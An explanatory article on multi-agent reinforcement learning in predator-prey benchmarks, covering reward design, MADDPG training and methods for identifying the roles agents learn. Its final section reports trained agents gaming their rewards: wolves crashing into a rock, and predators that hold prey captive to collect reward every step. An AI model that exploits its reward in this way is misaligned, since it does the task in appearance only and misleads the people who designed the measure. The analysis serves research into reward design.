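# Emergent strategies in predator-prey multi-agent environments: why learned behaviours diverge from intended roles

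## The predator-prey benchmark and how its agents learn

A predator-prey environment is a small simulated world in which some software agents chase and others flee. Researchers use these worlds to study how several agents learn at the same time. A designer sets the physics, labels some agents predators and others prey, and attaches points to certain events, such as a predator touching the prey, but does not program the chase itself. The agents then play the game thousands of times while a learning algorithm adjusts each one towards a higher score. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, which means training several agents by trial and error in one environment, where each affects the others' results. The agents often learn a recognisable hunt, but they also often settle on behaviour that the designer did not plan. They may find a cleverer strategy than the planned one, exploit the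 scoring, or never learn to hunt at all. Understanding why requires knowing exactly what earns points, what each agent can see and how training changes it.

### Hand-written hunters

The predator-prey problem, also called the "pursuit" problem, is older than the learning methods. Stone and Veloso (2000), in their survey *Multiagent Systems*, trace it to a 1986 paper by Benda and colleagues. In its usual form, four predators and one prey move on a grid of squares, and the predators win by surrounding the prey so that it cannot move. The prey moves at random and sometimes stands still, so it is slower on average than the predators.

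In several early studies, researchers wrote the predators' rules by hand, sometimes with unintended results. Stephens and Merx (1990) had each predator head for the nearest of the four squares next to the prey. The predators could not see one another, so two of them could head for the same square and block each other. Korf (1992) gave each predator an attraction to the prey and a repulsion from the other predators. The group then tended to close in from different sides, although no predator had a plan for surrounding the prey. Korf concluded that explicit cooperation is rarely necessary, because much coordination is "an emergent property of the interaction of greedy agents". This claim was too strong, since Haynes and Sen (1998) found versions of the game in which Korf's rule fails. But researchers still recognise that teamwork can emerge without being programmed, and this became far more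 important with learning agents, because nobody writes their individual rules either.

### Policies, rewards and Markov games

A learning agent is, at bottom, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Researchers call the rule a policy, and in current work it is usually a neural network: numbers describing the surroundings go in, a movement comes out. At every time step the environment also gives the agent one number, its reward. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

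Rᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + …

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i, rᵢ(0) is its reward at the first step, rᵢ(1) is its reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), the source of the standard continuous version of the game, sets γ to 0.95. At that setting, a touch worth 10 points now is worth about 6 if it comes ten steps later and about 3 if it comes 24 steps later.

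The formal object behind all this is the Markov game, which Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, date back to work by Shapley in 1953. For n agents it has these parts:

- S, the set of states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment: where everything is and how fast it is moving.
- A₁, …, Aₙ, the actions open to each agent.
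- O₁, …, Oₙ, the observations each agent can receive. An observation may leave out much of the state.
- T, the transition function. It takes the present state and everyone's actions and gives the next state, or the odds of each possible next state.
- r₁, …, rₙ, the reward functions, one for each agent.
- ρ (rho), the distribution from which the starting state comes.
- γ, the discount factor.

A policy πᵢ (pi) assigns a probability to each action in Aᵢ for every observation in Oᵢ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. The game has partial observation when an agent's observation omits part of the state.

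Every agent's return depends on every agent's policy, so there is no single best policy to search for. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If Jᵢ stands for the return agent i can expect, the condition is

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πᵢ, …, πₙ) ≥ Jᵢ(π₁, …, πᵢ′, …, πₙ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′ it might adopt. Suppose a prey sits in a dead end with two exits, and two predators share the points for catching it. If one predator guards the left exit and the other the right, neither gains by crossing over to its partner's side. The mirror image, with the predators swapped, is just as good an equilibrium. So even a complete solution of the game in this sense need not settle which predator ends up doing what.

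### The rules of simple tag

The standard continuous version is "simple tag", one of a family of two-dimensional games called the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, or MPE. Its code used to be part of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games, but the maintainers have moved it to a separate package, MPE2. By default, three predators with a top speed of 1.0 chase one prey, which has a top speed of 1.3 and accelerates harder. Two round obstacles block their paths. The agents start at random points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each axis, and an episode lasts 25 steps. At each step, an agent can do nothing or push itself left, right, down or up.

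According to the documentation for MPE2's *Simple Tag*, the prey gets −10 for each collision and the predators get +10. At every step, the source code measures the distance between each predator and the prey, and counts a collision if that distance is less than the sum of their radii, 0.125. By default the prey stays in play after a collision, so a contact that lasts three steps counts three times. For each predator touching the prey, the prey loses 10 points and every predator gains 10. If two predators touch the prey on the same step, the prey loses 20 points and all three predators gain 20, even if the third is on the far side of the arena. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with the +10 going to the predators as a group.

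The arena has no walls, so a faster prey could escape by running in a straight line forever. To prevent this, the environment penalises the prey for leaving. The penalty on each axis is zero up to a distance of 0.9 from the centre, then rises linearly to 1 point per step at the edge. Beyond the edge it grows as e^(2x−2), where x is the distance from the centre along that axis, up to a maximum of 10 at about x = 2.15. At x = 1.5, for example, the prey loses about 2.7 points per step. The penalties for the two axes are added together. Predators are not penalised for leaving. The code also includes a small reward for predators that get closer to the prey and a matching reward for prey that keep away, both off by default.

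Each agent receives its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the obstacles and all the other agents. The predators also receive the prey's velocity. No agent receives the velocity of another predator, so a predator has to use its partners' positions to infer which way they are moving. MPE2 uses the term "full observability" for this, and has a new setting that hides all but the nearest neighbours. Another new option starts the prey at half speed, then raises the speed in stages.

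In the code the predators are "adversaries" and the prey is a "good agent", whereas Lowe and colleagues call the prey the adversary, which can confuse a reader who goes from the paper to the code. The swap does not affect the networks, because they receive positions, velocities and points but never the labels.

### The grid capture game

A single predator can score in simple tag, but the grid version requires two to act together. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) uses a version in which eight predators hunt eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid. A predator can move in four directions, stand still or, if it is next to a prey, try to catch it. The catch succeeds only if two predators next to the same prey choose "catch" on the same step. The team then earns 10 points, and the prey and both its captors leave the grid, so the team can catch at most four prey. In some settings,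 the team loses points when a predator tries to catch prey alone. Each predator sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and an episode ends after 200 steps or once every predator has left.

The prey in this game do not learn. They move at random, like the prey in predator-prey games of the 1980s, and the only difficulty is getting two predators to take the right action together. Böhmer and colleagues point out that eight agents with six actions each have more than a million possible joint actions at every step.

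One common remedy is parameter sharing, which gives all agents of one kind the same network, so that they differ only in what they observe. Every predator's experience then trains all the predators. The method that Böhmer and colleagues proposed learned the grid game quickly with shared weights and far too slowly without them. The drawback is that sharing can make agents behave alike. Stone and Veloso had already noted that agents with identical decision rules act differently only if their sensory input differs. A designer can add an agent's number or role to the input so that the network can learn a different behaviour for each agent or role.

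### One training loop, step by step

Lowe and colleagues trained their agents with an algorithm they developed, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). It addresses a problem that arises when several agents learn at once. As a predator's partners and prey change their behaviour, a move that worked earlier in training may fail later, although the physics has not changed. Noise is another problem. Lowe and colleagues consider N agents that each pick 0 or 1 by tossing a coin and score only if all of them pick 1. They prove that a single trial points the learning in the right direction with probability 0.5 to the power N, which is one in eight for three agents and one in 256 for eight.

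MADDPG gives each agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy, and its only input is that agent's own observation. The critic estimates the agent's expected return from the observations and actions of all the agents. Because the critic's input includes everyone's actions, changes in the other agents' policies no longer make the environment appear unstable to the critic.

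1. Each actor takes in its agent's observation and puts out a movement. The algorithm adds random noise, so that the agent also tries moves its policy would not have produced.
2. The environment moves everyone and hands out the rewards. The algorithm stores the whole event (all observations, actions and rewards, and the observations that followed) in a replay buffer, a memory with room for a million entries.
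3. After every 100 new entries, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and uses it to update the networks.
4. It corrects each critic. The target is y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′, the reward that agent i received plus the discounted value of the next situation, Qᵢ′, according to a slow-moving copy of the critic. Suppose a predator received nothing on this step, but the copy values the next situation at 8 points. The target is 0 + 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If the critic's estimate was 5, training nudges it upwards.
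5. It adjusts each actor. The algorithm computes how the critic's estimate would change if the agent's own movement were slightly different, and shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the estimate.
6. It moves the slow copies of all the networks one per cent of the way towards the current versions, which keeps the targets in step 4 from jumping about.

Over many rounds, step 4 carries the value of a touch backwards to the moves that led to it, and step 5 makes those moves more likely. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and the actors choose their moves using only their own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

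The results depend heavily on how fast the prey is relative to the predators. When the prey was 30 per cent faster, as it is in today's default, MADDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 11.0 times per episode on average. When the prey was twice as fast, the figure fell to 0.2. At the lower speed, Lowe and colleagues also tested DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, and DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The team trained only three times per setting, so the smaller differences deserve some caution, but the fiftyfold drop at the higher prey speed is large enough to trust.

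The same algorithm can also produce predators that perform differently from one training run to the next. Zhang and Mazumdar took a prey from an earlier training run, froze its policy, and trained two predators against it five times with each of three algorithms. The MADDPG predators finished with an average reward of 30.2 and a standard deviation of 9.5 across the five runs. MAPPO, another algorithm with a centralised critic, averaged 35.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9, and their own risk-averse method averaged 36.7 with a standard deviation of 2.7. The prey did not change between runs, so MADDPG's wide spread must come from differences in how the predators learned.

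Theory does little to rule this out. Existing guarantees that learning will reach an equilibrium mostly cover games in which two players' rewards sum to zero or everyone cooperates. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for single-move games. Simple tag falls outside both groups because, with each touch, the three predators gain 30 points in total and the prey loses 10.

### The benchmark in 2026, and what designers expect to see

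According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few people still use MADDPG, though its centralised critic has spread widely. The MPE games remain in use. *MASTARS* (November 2026) called MPE a standard benchmark and tested on simple tag with three slower predators and one faster prey. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, used MPE alongside the much more demanding StarCraft combat tasks. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) ran each agent through about 30 million steps of simple tag, with two chasers instead of three and episodes of 100 steps instead of 25.

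Papers that report results on "predator-prey" may be using quite different games. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prey is caught as soon as it is within range of two predators, so the predators have no "catch" action to coordinate. The prey moves at random but does not take any step that would bring it within a predator's range. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts 20 predators and 10 prey on a small grid, splits the reward for a capture among the captors, and adds a bonus for getting closer. In one of its settings, *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) uses a world that wraps around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other.

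*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an unusual variant in which the predators earn points only when several of them touch the prey at once. The prey loses a point in that case but gains one whenever exactly one predator touches it. The "prey" therefore has a reason to seek out a lone predator rather than flee.

Designers usually expect particular behaviour from each side. In simple tag, no predator can run down the faster prey in the open, so the predators should chase together, block escape routes and close in from several sides, while the prey flees and dodges round the obstacles. *MASTARS* lists the game among tasks that require coordination. But the reward has no term for any of these behaviours. A predator earns points only for contact with the prey, so it learns to encircle only if doing so brings contacts, and any other behaviour that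 brings as many, as soon, scores just as well. To produce predators with particular hunting styles, *SLICR* (2026) kept the game's own reward for direct pursuit and added incentives for the other styles, such as approaching the point the prey was heading for, coming at it from different directions, or keeping apart from one another.

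## What a role is, and how to tell which one an agent has learned

The "role" of a predator in a game like simple tag can mean three things, which are easily confused. An agent's assigned role is what the designer gives it in the code: a label, a set of abilities and a reward function. Its intended role is the behaviour the designer expects from that label, which may be stated in a paper's introduction or exist only in the designer's head. Its enacted role is how it behaves after training, which an observer can see only in recordings.

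Suppose three trained predators are hunting in simple tag. One follows close behind the prey. Another waits beside an obstacle, and the prey keeps running into it while fleeing from its partner. The third drifts near the edge of the arena and never comes close to the prey. All three have the same assigned role, since the game gives them the same abilities and the same reward. They also have the same intended role, which is to help close in on the prey from several sides. Their enacted roles are chaser, blocker and bystander. These enacted roles can't be told apart from the predators' scores, because the bystander receives the same shared reward as its partners.

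Designers can keep expecting a role after the rules stop requiring it. *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (2018) describes the original grid game, in which predators could win only by surrounding the prey. Designers still expect predators to surround the prey in simple tag, although its rules don't require this.

An enacted role can also change. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, each predator generally kept the same role over repeated hunts but could also swap roles with another. Saying that a predator blocked in a particular hunt is therefore safer than calling it a blocker.

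### Roles that nobody wrote

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (Williams, 2006) uses an older distinction between exogenous roles, which the designer builds in, and endogenous roles, which arise as the agents organise themselves. Williams simulated tribes of creatures that searched for bricks, carried them home and stacked them into towers. The signals the creatures could send were exogenous, but the division of labour was endogenous because all members of a tribe began with the same capabilities.

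The distinction applies to a role in a particular simulation, not to the role in general. Williams pointed out that a feature written by hand in one simulation could arise without help in another. For example, a programmer can write a predator that intercepts its prey by always heading for the point where they will meet, and a learning predator may come to do the same without being told to. *SLICR* falls in between because it rewards predators for heading towards that point but leaves them to learn how.

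Researchers often call endogenous behaviour "emergent". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that people used the word to avoid explaining things, and they proposed a test with three conditions. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions, an observer describes the running system in different terms, and the link between the two descriptions is unobvious enough to surprise the observer. Because surprise fades with familiarity, a behaviour can stop passing the test without changing. Ronald and colleagues noted that simulated flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer passes, because the technique has become so familiar in computer graphics.

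Ronald and colleagues also discussed a rival definition by Luc Steels, which works better for learned hunting. Steels had a robot programmed to avoid obstacles and seek walls, and the two behaviours together made it follow walls. He called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither sensed nor used the category "equidistance to the wall". Ronald and colleagues disagreed, arguing that anyone who knew the two behaviours could predict it.

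A hunting strategy is emergent in Steels's sense if neither the reward nor the code contains it, whether or not anyone expected it. Encirclement in simple tag and drifting at the edge of the arena are both emergent, though designers hope only for the first. Calling a behaviour emergent therefore does not establish whether it departs from the intended role, or whether the departure is a good one.

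### Scoring a departure from the plan

When predators depart from the designer's plan, they may have found a better strategy or failed to learn the planned one. Watching them doesn't always show which happened, but comparing average returns can. Let J(learned) be the average return of predators with the learned behaviour, and J(intended) the average return of predators that behave as the designer planned, under the same reward and against the same opponents.

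- If J(learned) is higher and the behaviour serves the purpose of the game, the predators have found an unforeseen solution.
- If J(learned) is higher but the behaviour defeats the purpose, it is a reward exploit. Training has worked, and the fault lies in the reward.
- If J(learned) is lower, and training has levelled off, it is a learning trap. A better-paid behaviour exists, but training does not get there.

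If the learned and intended behaviours score equally, the designer had pictured one of several equally good solutions. An unforeseen solution and a reward exploit both score higher than the intended behaviour, so telling them apart requires a judgement about purpose, preferably with the help of a measure not used in training, such as whether the prey still has an escape route.

The test is hard to apply because someone has to produce predators that carry out the intended behaviour. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) compares trained predators with two kinds written by hand. "Chasers" accelerate straight at the prey. "Spring" predators do the same, but imaginary springs between them constrain their positions and speeds, so each one's movement depends on its partners'. Predators trained with MADDPG earned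 roughly ten times as much reward per trial as the hand-written teams, and the Spring team did better than the Chasers. If the intended role was to hunt in a linked formation, the trained predators learned an unforeseen solution.

The Spring team is a crude version of teamwork, however, and comparing agents with a poor version of the plan makes whatever they have learned look better. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses a stronger baseline, a hand-written strategy called Pincer, in which three pursuers encircle the evader and use knowledge of its escape rule to cut off its routes. Pincer stopped working once the pursuers' speed fell to about 80 per cent of the evader's. Grupen's best learned team, which had trained against an evader whose speed advantage grew in stages, still made captures at 50 per cent. Beating Pincer is much better evidence of an unforeseen solution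 than beating the Spring team.

Which role an agent appears to have learned also depends on its opponents. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained three pursuers and one evader together, then froze the evader's policy and gave it different pursuers. Some were Chasers, and others were "Interceptors", which head for the nearest point where they can meet the evader if it keeps its current course. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

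| Pursuers | Total hits on the evader |
|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 |
| 2 Chasers, 1 Interceptor | 907 |
| 1 Chaser, 2 Interceptors | 1,109 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 |
| 3 trained pursuers | 99,700 |

How well this evader evades, and even how it moves, depends on who is chasing it. Against Chasers it looks almost uncatchable, taking about one hit every seven episodes, but the pursuers it trained with hit it about 100 times per episode. With the same policy, it circled at an average radius of 0.50 to 0.55 when it faced the hand-written pursuers and 0.75 to 0.85 when it faced the trained ones.

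The same problem affects predators. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators and two prey together on small grids, then froze some of the predators and trained new prey against them. On a five-by-five grid with no limit on stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey. The predators' earlier scores had therefore depended partly on weaknesses in the prey they trained with. A fair comparison would test the learned and intended behaviours against the same range of opponents, including some that neither has met, and report any opponent that reverses the result.

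### Position maps

Researchers have to identify a behaviour before they can score it, and the simplest way is to watch the agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names three learned strategies from snapshots of hunts. In "split up", three pursuers push the evader against a wall and divide into two groups to block it from both directions. In "ambush", eight pursuers move in a circle before closing in. The third strategy is called "stalking". A few snapshots are not enough to establish how often a pattern occurs or whether the pursuers are responding to one another.

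A heat map uses all the data by counting how many time steps an agent spends in each cell of the arena. A predator that spends most of its time near the prey may be a chaser, and one that stays in a particular gap may be a blocker. Sharma and colleagues made such maps for their evader with 25, 400 and 10,000 cells, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of cells that account for most of the variation. The 25-cell map separated the conditions best. Standard classification programs could then use the evader's positions to identify which team had been chasing it, with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy.

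That is strong evidence that the evader behaved differently, but it does not explain the difference. A heat map also does not show the order of events, so a predator that reaches a gap before the prey can leave the same marks as one that arrives too late.

A map of positions relative to the evader is more informative. Grupen recorded the angle from which each of three pursuers approached the evader at the moment of capture, over 100 successful hunts per strategy. "Greedy" pursuers, which run straight at the evader and ignore their teammates, came from all angles about equally. So did the Pincer pursuers, although their strategy is to adjust to one another. In another learned team, where each pursuer saw only itself and the evader, each one always made its captures from its own particular angle.

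These results suggest that a map is an unreliable guide to teamwork. The Pincer team coordinated constantly but produced a flat map. The pursuers that could not see one another produced the most orderly map, even though they did not interact during the hunt. They had learned fixed habits that happened to fit together, and Grupen considered them over-committed because the habits failed when the evader became much faster. The best learned team fell between these extremes, as each pursuer had a preferred angle but could depart from it.

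### Convergent cross mapping

Detecting whether one predator affects another requires a measure of influence. Barton and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, borrowed one from ecology called convergent cross mapping. If predator X influences predator Y, then Y's path should carry traces of X's path, and it should be possible to work out where X was by looking only at Y. The calculation goes like this:

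1. Describe Y's recent history at time t by a list of its positions, y(t) = (Y(t), Y(t−τ), …, Y(t−(E−1)τ)), where τ (tau) is a fixed delay and E is the number of positions in the list.
2. Search the rest of the recording for the times t₁, t₂, … at which Y's recent history was most similar.
3. Look up where X was at those times, and take a weighted average in which closer matches count for more: X̂(t) = w₁X(t₁) + w₂X(t₂) + …
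4. Measure how well the estimates X̂ match X's real positions, then repeat with longer and longer stretches of the recording. If X influences Y, the match should improve and then level off. This is the "convergence" in the name.

Recovering X from Y is evidence that X influences Y, rather than the reverse, because X's influence leaves information about X in Y.

Two predators that chase the same prey will have related paths even if they ignore each other. To account for this, Barton and colleagues replaced one predator's movements during testing with those of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which had nothing to do with the prey. If the remaining predators responded to the replaced one, traces of the pendulum's motion should have appeared in their paths.

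Each team trained for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps and was then recorded in ten test episodes of 2,000 steps. The prey's top speed was 25 per cent higher than the predators'. The pendulum strongly influenced the Spring predators, as expected, because the springs tied them to it. It had no detectable influence on the Chasers. The MADDPG predators scored far more than either of these teams, but the pendulum influenced them hardly more than it did the Chasers, and they showed almost no sign of coordinating.

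These predators may still have been working as a team. They had never trained with a partner that swung like a pendulum, and they may respond differently to one that hunts. More importantly, the method detects only moment-to-moment influence. It would find none among Grupen's pursuers that could not see one another, yet those pursuers still divided up the angles of attack.

### Copying and swapping predators

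Another experiment from the same laboratory suggests that MADDPG predators do divide the work. *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) used two teams of three predators from separate training runs. All the predators had the same size, speed and acceleration, but each had its own network. The researchers then made teams of copies, in which one predator's policy controlled all three bodies, and ran every team for 1,000 episodes.

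In both cases the original team hit the prey more often than any of the three teams made by replacing two predators with copies of the third. Those three teams also differed significantly from one another. If all the predators had learned the same strategy, the replacements should have made no difference. Fernandez and colleagues concluded that each predator had learned a strategy of its own that helped the team.

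The first half of that conclusion, that the policies differ, is secure. The second half is less certain because each copied predator also had to hunt with partners it had never trained with, which could lower the score even if no predator had a special role. A more varied team is also not necessarily better. Among hand-written predators, three Interceptors averaged 1.55 hits per episode against the prey from one run, and replacing one with a Chaser cut the average to 1.16.

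The finding need not contradict Barton and colleagues, because predators can learn different but complementary habits without reacting to one another during the hunt.

Atif and colleagues combined several such measures in 2026, and wrote down their predictions before computing any of them. Their predators learned by updating a table with one value for every state and action, and each could capture prey alone. The most useful measure asks whether "the pair beats its parts". Let C(1,2) be the number of captures per step when predators 1 and 2 hunt together, C(1,r) and C(r,2) the number when one of them hunts with a partner that moves at random, and C(r,r) the number for two random predators. The pair's extra gain is

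G = C(1,2) − C(1,r) − C(r,2) + C(r,r)

Suppose the pair makes 0.10 captures per step, its members make 0.06 and 0.05 with random partners, and two random predators make 0.02. Then G = 0.10 − 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.01, so hunting together adds one capture every hundred steps. G is zero when the two predators' separate contributions simply add up. For larger teams, *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) estimates each agent's Shapley value, the amount it adds to the result, averaged over all the groups of teammates it could join.

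Atif and colleagues counted a team as coordinated only if G was positive and the predators either caught prey together or flanked it more often than random predators did. They tested 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina on a small grid. In 20 of them, both trained predators were beside the prey at the moment of capture more often than random predators were. But in 21 they flanked the prey less often than random predators did, mostly because they approached from the same side. G was positive in only two combinations, and in neither of those when the predators always took their best move instead of making 10 per cent of their moves at random. They found no coordination on a larger grid.

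The result shows that predators arriving together is weak evidence of pack hunting. A viewer would probably have called this behaviour pack hunting, but two predators that each run at the nearest prey would look the same. The result does not carry over to games in which one predator cannot succeed alone. Random predators are also a demanding baseline for flanking, because they often end up on opposite sides of the prey by chance.

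### Concept interventions

All these experiments change who is in the team. Grupen changed what an agent's network estimates about its teammates, leaving the teammates as they were. This requires a special kind of network, the concept bottleneck policy. One part of the network turns the agent's observation into estimates of quantities that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or the direction it is facing. The other part chooses an action, and the estimates are all it receives. Training minimises

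L = L(reward) + λ·L(concepts)

where L(reward) is the usual loss of the learning algorithm, L(concepts) measures the errors in the estimates, and λ (lambda) sets how much those errors matter. The agent earns no reward for accurate estimates.

After training, a researcher can overwrite one of an agent's estimates with a fixed value and let the agents play on. The effect of the intervention is the average return without it minus the average return with it. If an agent relies on its estimate of where a teammate is, overwriting that estimate should lower the team's return. If the return doesn't change, the agent was not using the estimate.

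Grupen tried this in a cooking game where two agents bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup, so the results are about the method, not predators. In a kitchen with a full set of equipment on each side, some pairs learned to share the work and others to cook separately. Overwriting everything an agent estimated about its teammate sharply reduced the reward of a pair that shared the work and had no effect on a pair that cooked separately. In a kitchen where a barrier forced the agents to pass items across, the same change cut the reward almost to zero for every pair.

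When Grupen overwrote one estimate at a time, only overwriting the estimate of the direction the teammate was facing affected the reward. The fixed value might have confused the network, so Grupen repeated the test with directions that the agents often met in play, and the reward still fell. New agents trained without the direction concept came to rely on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Coordination that depends on a single cue is likely to break down with a new partner.

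The same technique can identify a bystander, an agent that contributes nothing to its team. Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself should severely impair it, so if the team's reward stays the same, the agent was a bystander. In a capture-the-flag game, the technique also distinguished the enacted roles of two teammates. For one agent, the team did worse only when the researcher overwrote its estimates of itself, its own flag and the opposing attacker, which suggested that it was a defender. For its partner, the estimates of both flags and of every agent mattered, which suggested that it was an attacker, and replays confirmed both roles.

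The technique requires the simulator to supply the true value of every concept during training, and an ordinary MADDPG predator has no concept estimates to overwrite. Setting λ too high also stops the agents from learning the task. Agents with the bottleneck did as well as agents without it when λ was 0.5 or below, but their reward fell to zero in most of the kitchens when λ was 5 or above.

Results can also be misleading. In a game about cleaning a river so that fruit will grow, interventions affected two agents' rewards together, as though they were coordinating. A closer analysis found that one of them depended on a third agent, which cleaned the river. When the intervention disrupted that dependence, the dependent agent collided with its supposed partner.

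### Whether "blocker" is only in the observer's eye

A sceptic could say that "blocker" is only a label people give a moving dot, since the network was never given the category and viewers who expect teamwork will see it. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* offers some support for this view. Its predators learned hunts that look elaborate using simple rules that link situations to actions, with no built-in mechanism for reasoning about what others think or want.

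Numerical measures can also suggest coordination where there is none. On their larger grid, Atif and colleagues found that one predator's move revealed more about its partner's move when both were coded to pick the first action on the list, a step to the right, whenever several looked equally good. The predators seemed to be moving together only because they shared this default, and they never coordinated by the stricter definition. Grupen found a similar problem with a measure of how strongly pursuers' actions influence one another. The score for the greedy pursuers rose slightly at low speeds, although they are designed to ignore their teammates. Grupen called this "phantom coordination".

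Some newer methods use an algorithm to separate roles. *R3DM* (2025) derives a role from an agent's past observations and actions, and trains it to carry as much information as possible about what the agent will do next. *ExRole* (2026) does something similar for teams of language models, by grouping turns according to what they predict about later behaviour. Roles found this way are not just a matter of taste, because they can be judged by how well they predict behaviour. Naming them still takes interpretation, which even in *ExRole* comes after the clustering.

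Calling a predator a blocker implies two claims that can be true or false whatever anyone calls it. The first is that it stands where the prey would otherwise escape, which an experimenter can check with a position map. The second is that standing there leads to more captures. A correlation cannot establish this, because the prey's position affects both where the predator stands and when captures happen. An experimenter has to move or replace the predator and count the captures again. If the number does not change, the predator's position was not leading to more captures.

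A stronger claim is that the predator stands there because of what its partners are doing. To test this, the experimenter must keep the prey's behaviour the same and change either the partners' behaviour, as Barton and colleagues did, or the predator's estimate of them, as Grupen did. A predator might fail this test and still be a real blocker out of habit. The difference will matter when it gets new partners, because a habit that suited the old ones may leave open a gap that the new ones don't cover.

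An agent can also influence a partner without helping it. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a way of training teams to influence each other usefully, gives two contrasting cases from a predator-prey game. In one, a predator's move strongly affects its teammate but disrupts it and lowers the team's return. In the other, a predator gives way, which brings it no closer to the prey but lets its teammate reach a better position for a later capture. An experimenter who measured only the effect on the teammate's movements would prefer the disruptive move, and one who measured only distance from the prey might conclude that the predator that gave way was not contributing.

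## When the reward favours something other than hunting

### The wolf that ran into a rock

In 2021, a game about wolves and sheep spread across the Chinese web because its software wolves had learned to kill themselves instead of hunting. Many social media users saw their own burnout in the wolf. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing about AI, gives the scoring. A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a rock, which ended its run. It also lost 0.1 points for every second without a catch, a penalty meant to make it hurry. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and were running into the rock.

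Suppose a chase lasts T seconds and ends in a capture with probability q. Its average score is

10q − 0.1T

An immediate crash scores −1, so crashing is the better choice whenever

q < (0.1T − 1) / 10

For a 30-second chase, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a wolf with less than a one-in-five chance of catching the sheep does better by crashing. The 30 seconds is illustrative, because the scoring does not fix the length of a chase. For a 60-second chase, the threshold rises to 0.5. Crashing is never better if the chase takes less than 10 seconds, and it is always better if the chase takes more than 110 seconds, even when the wolf is certain to catch the sheep.

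An untrained wolf moves mostly at random, so its q is close to zero. It then loses about 3 points in a 30-second chase but only 1 in a crash, so training pushes it towards crashing into the rock. A wolf that crashes early gets little practice at chasing, so its q stays low. Yet a wolf that caught the sheep nine times in ten would average 9 − 3 = 6 points from the same 30-second chase.

One of the designers, Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. With more training iterations, the wolves eventually learned to catch sheep. If crashing had scored highest, more training should have made them better at crashing. Crashing was therefore a learning trap, though a shallow one, since the wolves escaped it without any reported change to the scoring. The penalties created the trap, because without the time penalty a failed chase would have lost no points and hitting the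 rock would always have scored worse.

A time penalty has this effect only if the agent can end the episode early without a large penalty. In a pursuit game from *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020), the predators receive 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 points on every step without one, for up to 500 steps. The game has no rock that would let them end the episode early. Predators that never catch the prey always lose 50 points, so giving up does not reduce their penalty. But because all failures score the same, untrained predators get no indication of how to improve. However, the predators start in a ring around the prey, which should make a lucky early capture more likely.

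### Paying for contact or for the kill

More training brought the wolves back to hunting. In other games, more training leads away from the intended hunt because another behaviour pays better.

The simplest cause is a reward for touching the prey instead of killing it. In simple tag, a predator is rewarded for every step of contact, so it gains by staying in contact for as long as it can. In the version used by Barton and colleagues, a collision bumped the agents slightly, which makes unbroken contact harder but does not remove the incentive.

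*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) is a platform that can simulate up to a million agents on a grid. In its pursuit game, predators gain points for attacking prey, and prey lose points when attacked. After training, neighbouring predators joined up to enclose the prey and keep them captive, "by which they can get reward every step afterward".

Whether the enclosure counts as a reward exploit depends on the purpose of the game. Predators won the original grid game by surrounding the prey, so by that standard the enclosure is what the designer wanted. Zheng and colleagues present it as a successful example of local cooperation. But if a designer wanted to model predators that kill and eat, it would be a reward exploit, because the predators earn more points by delaying the kill.

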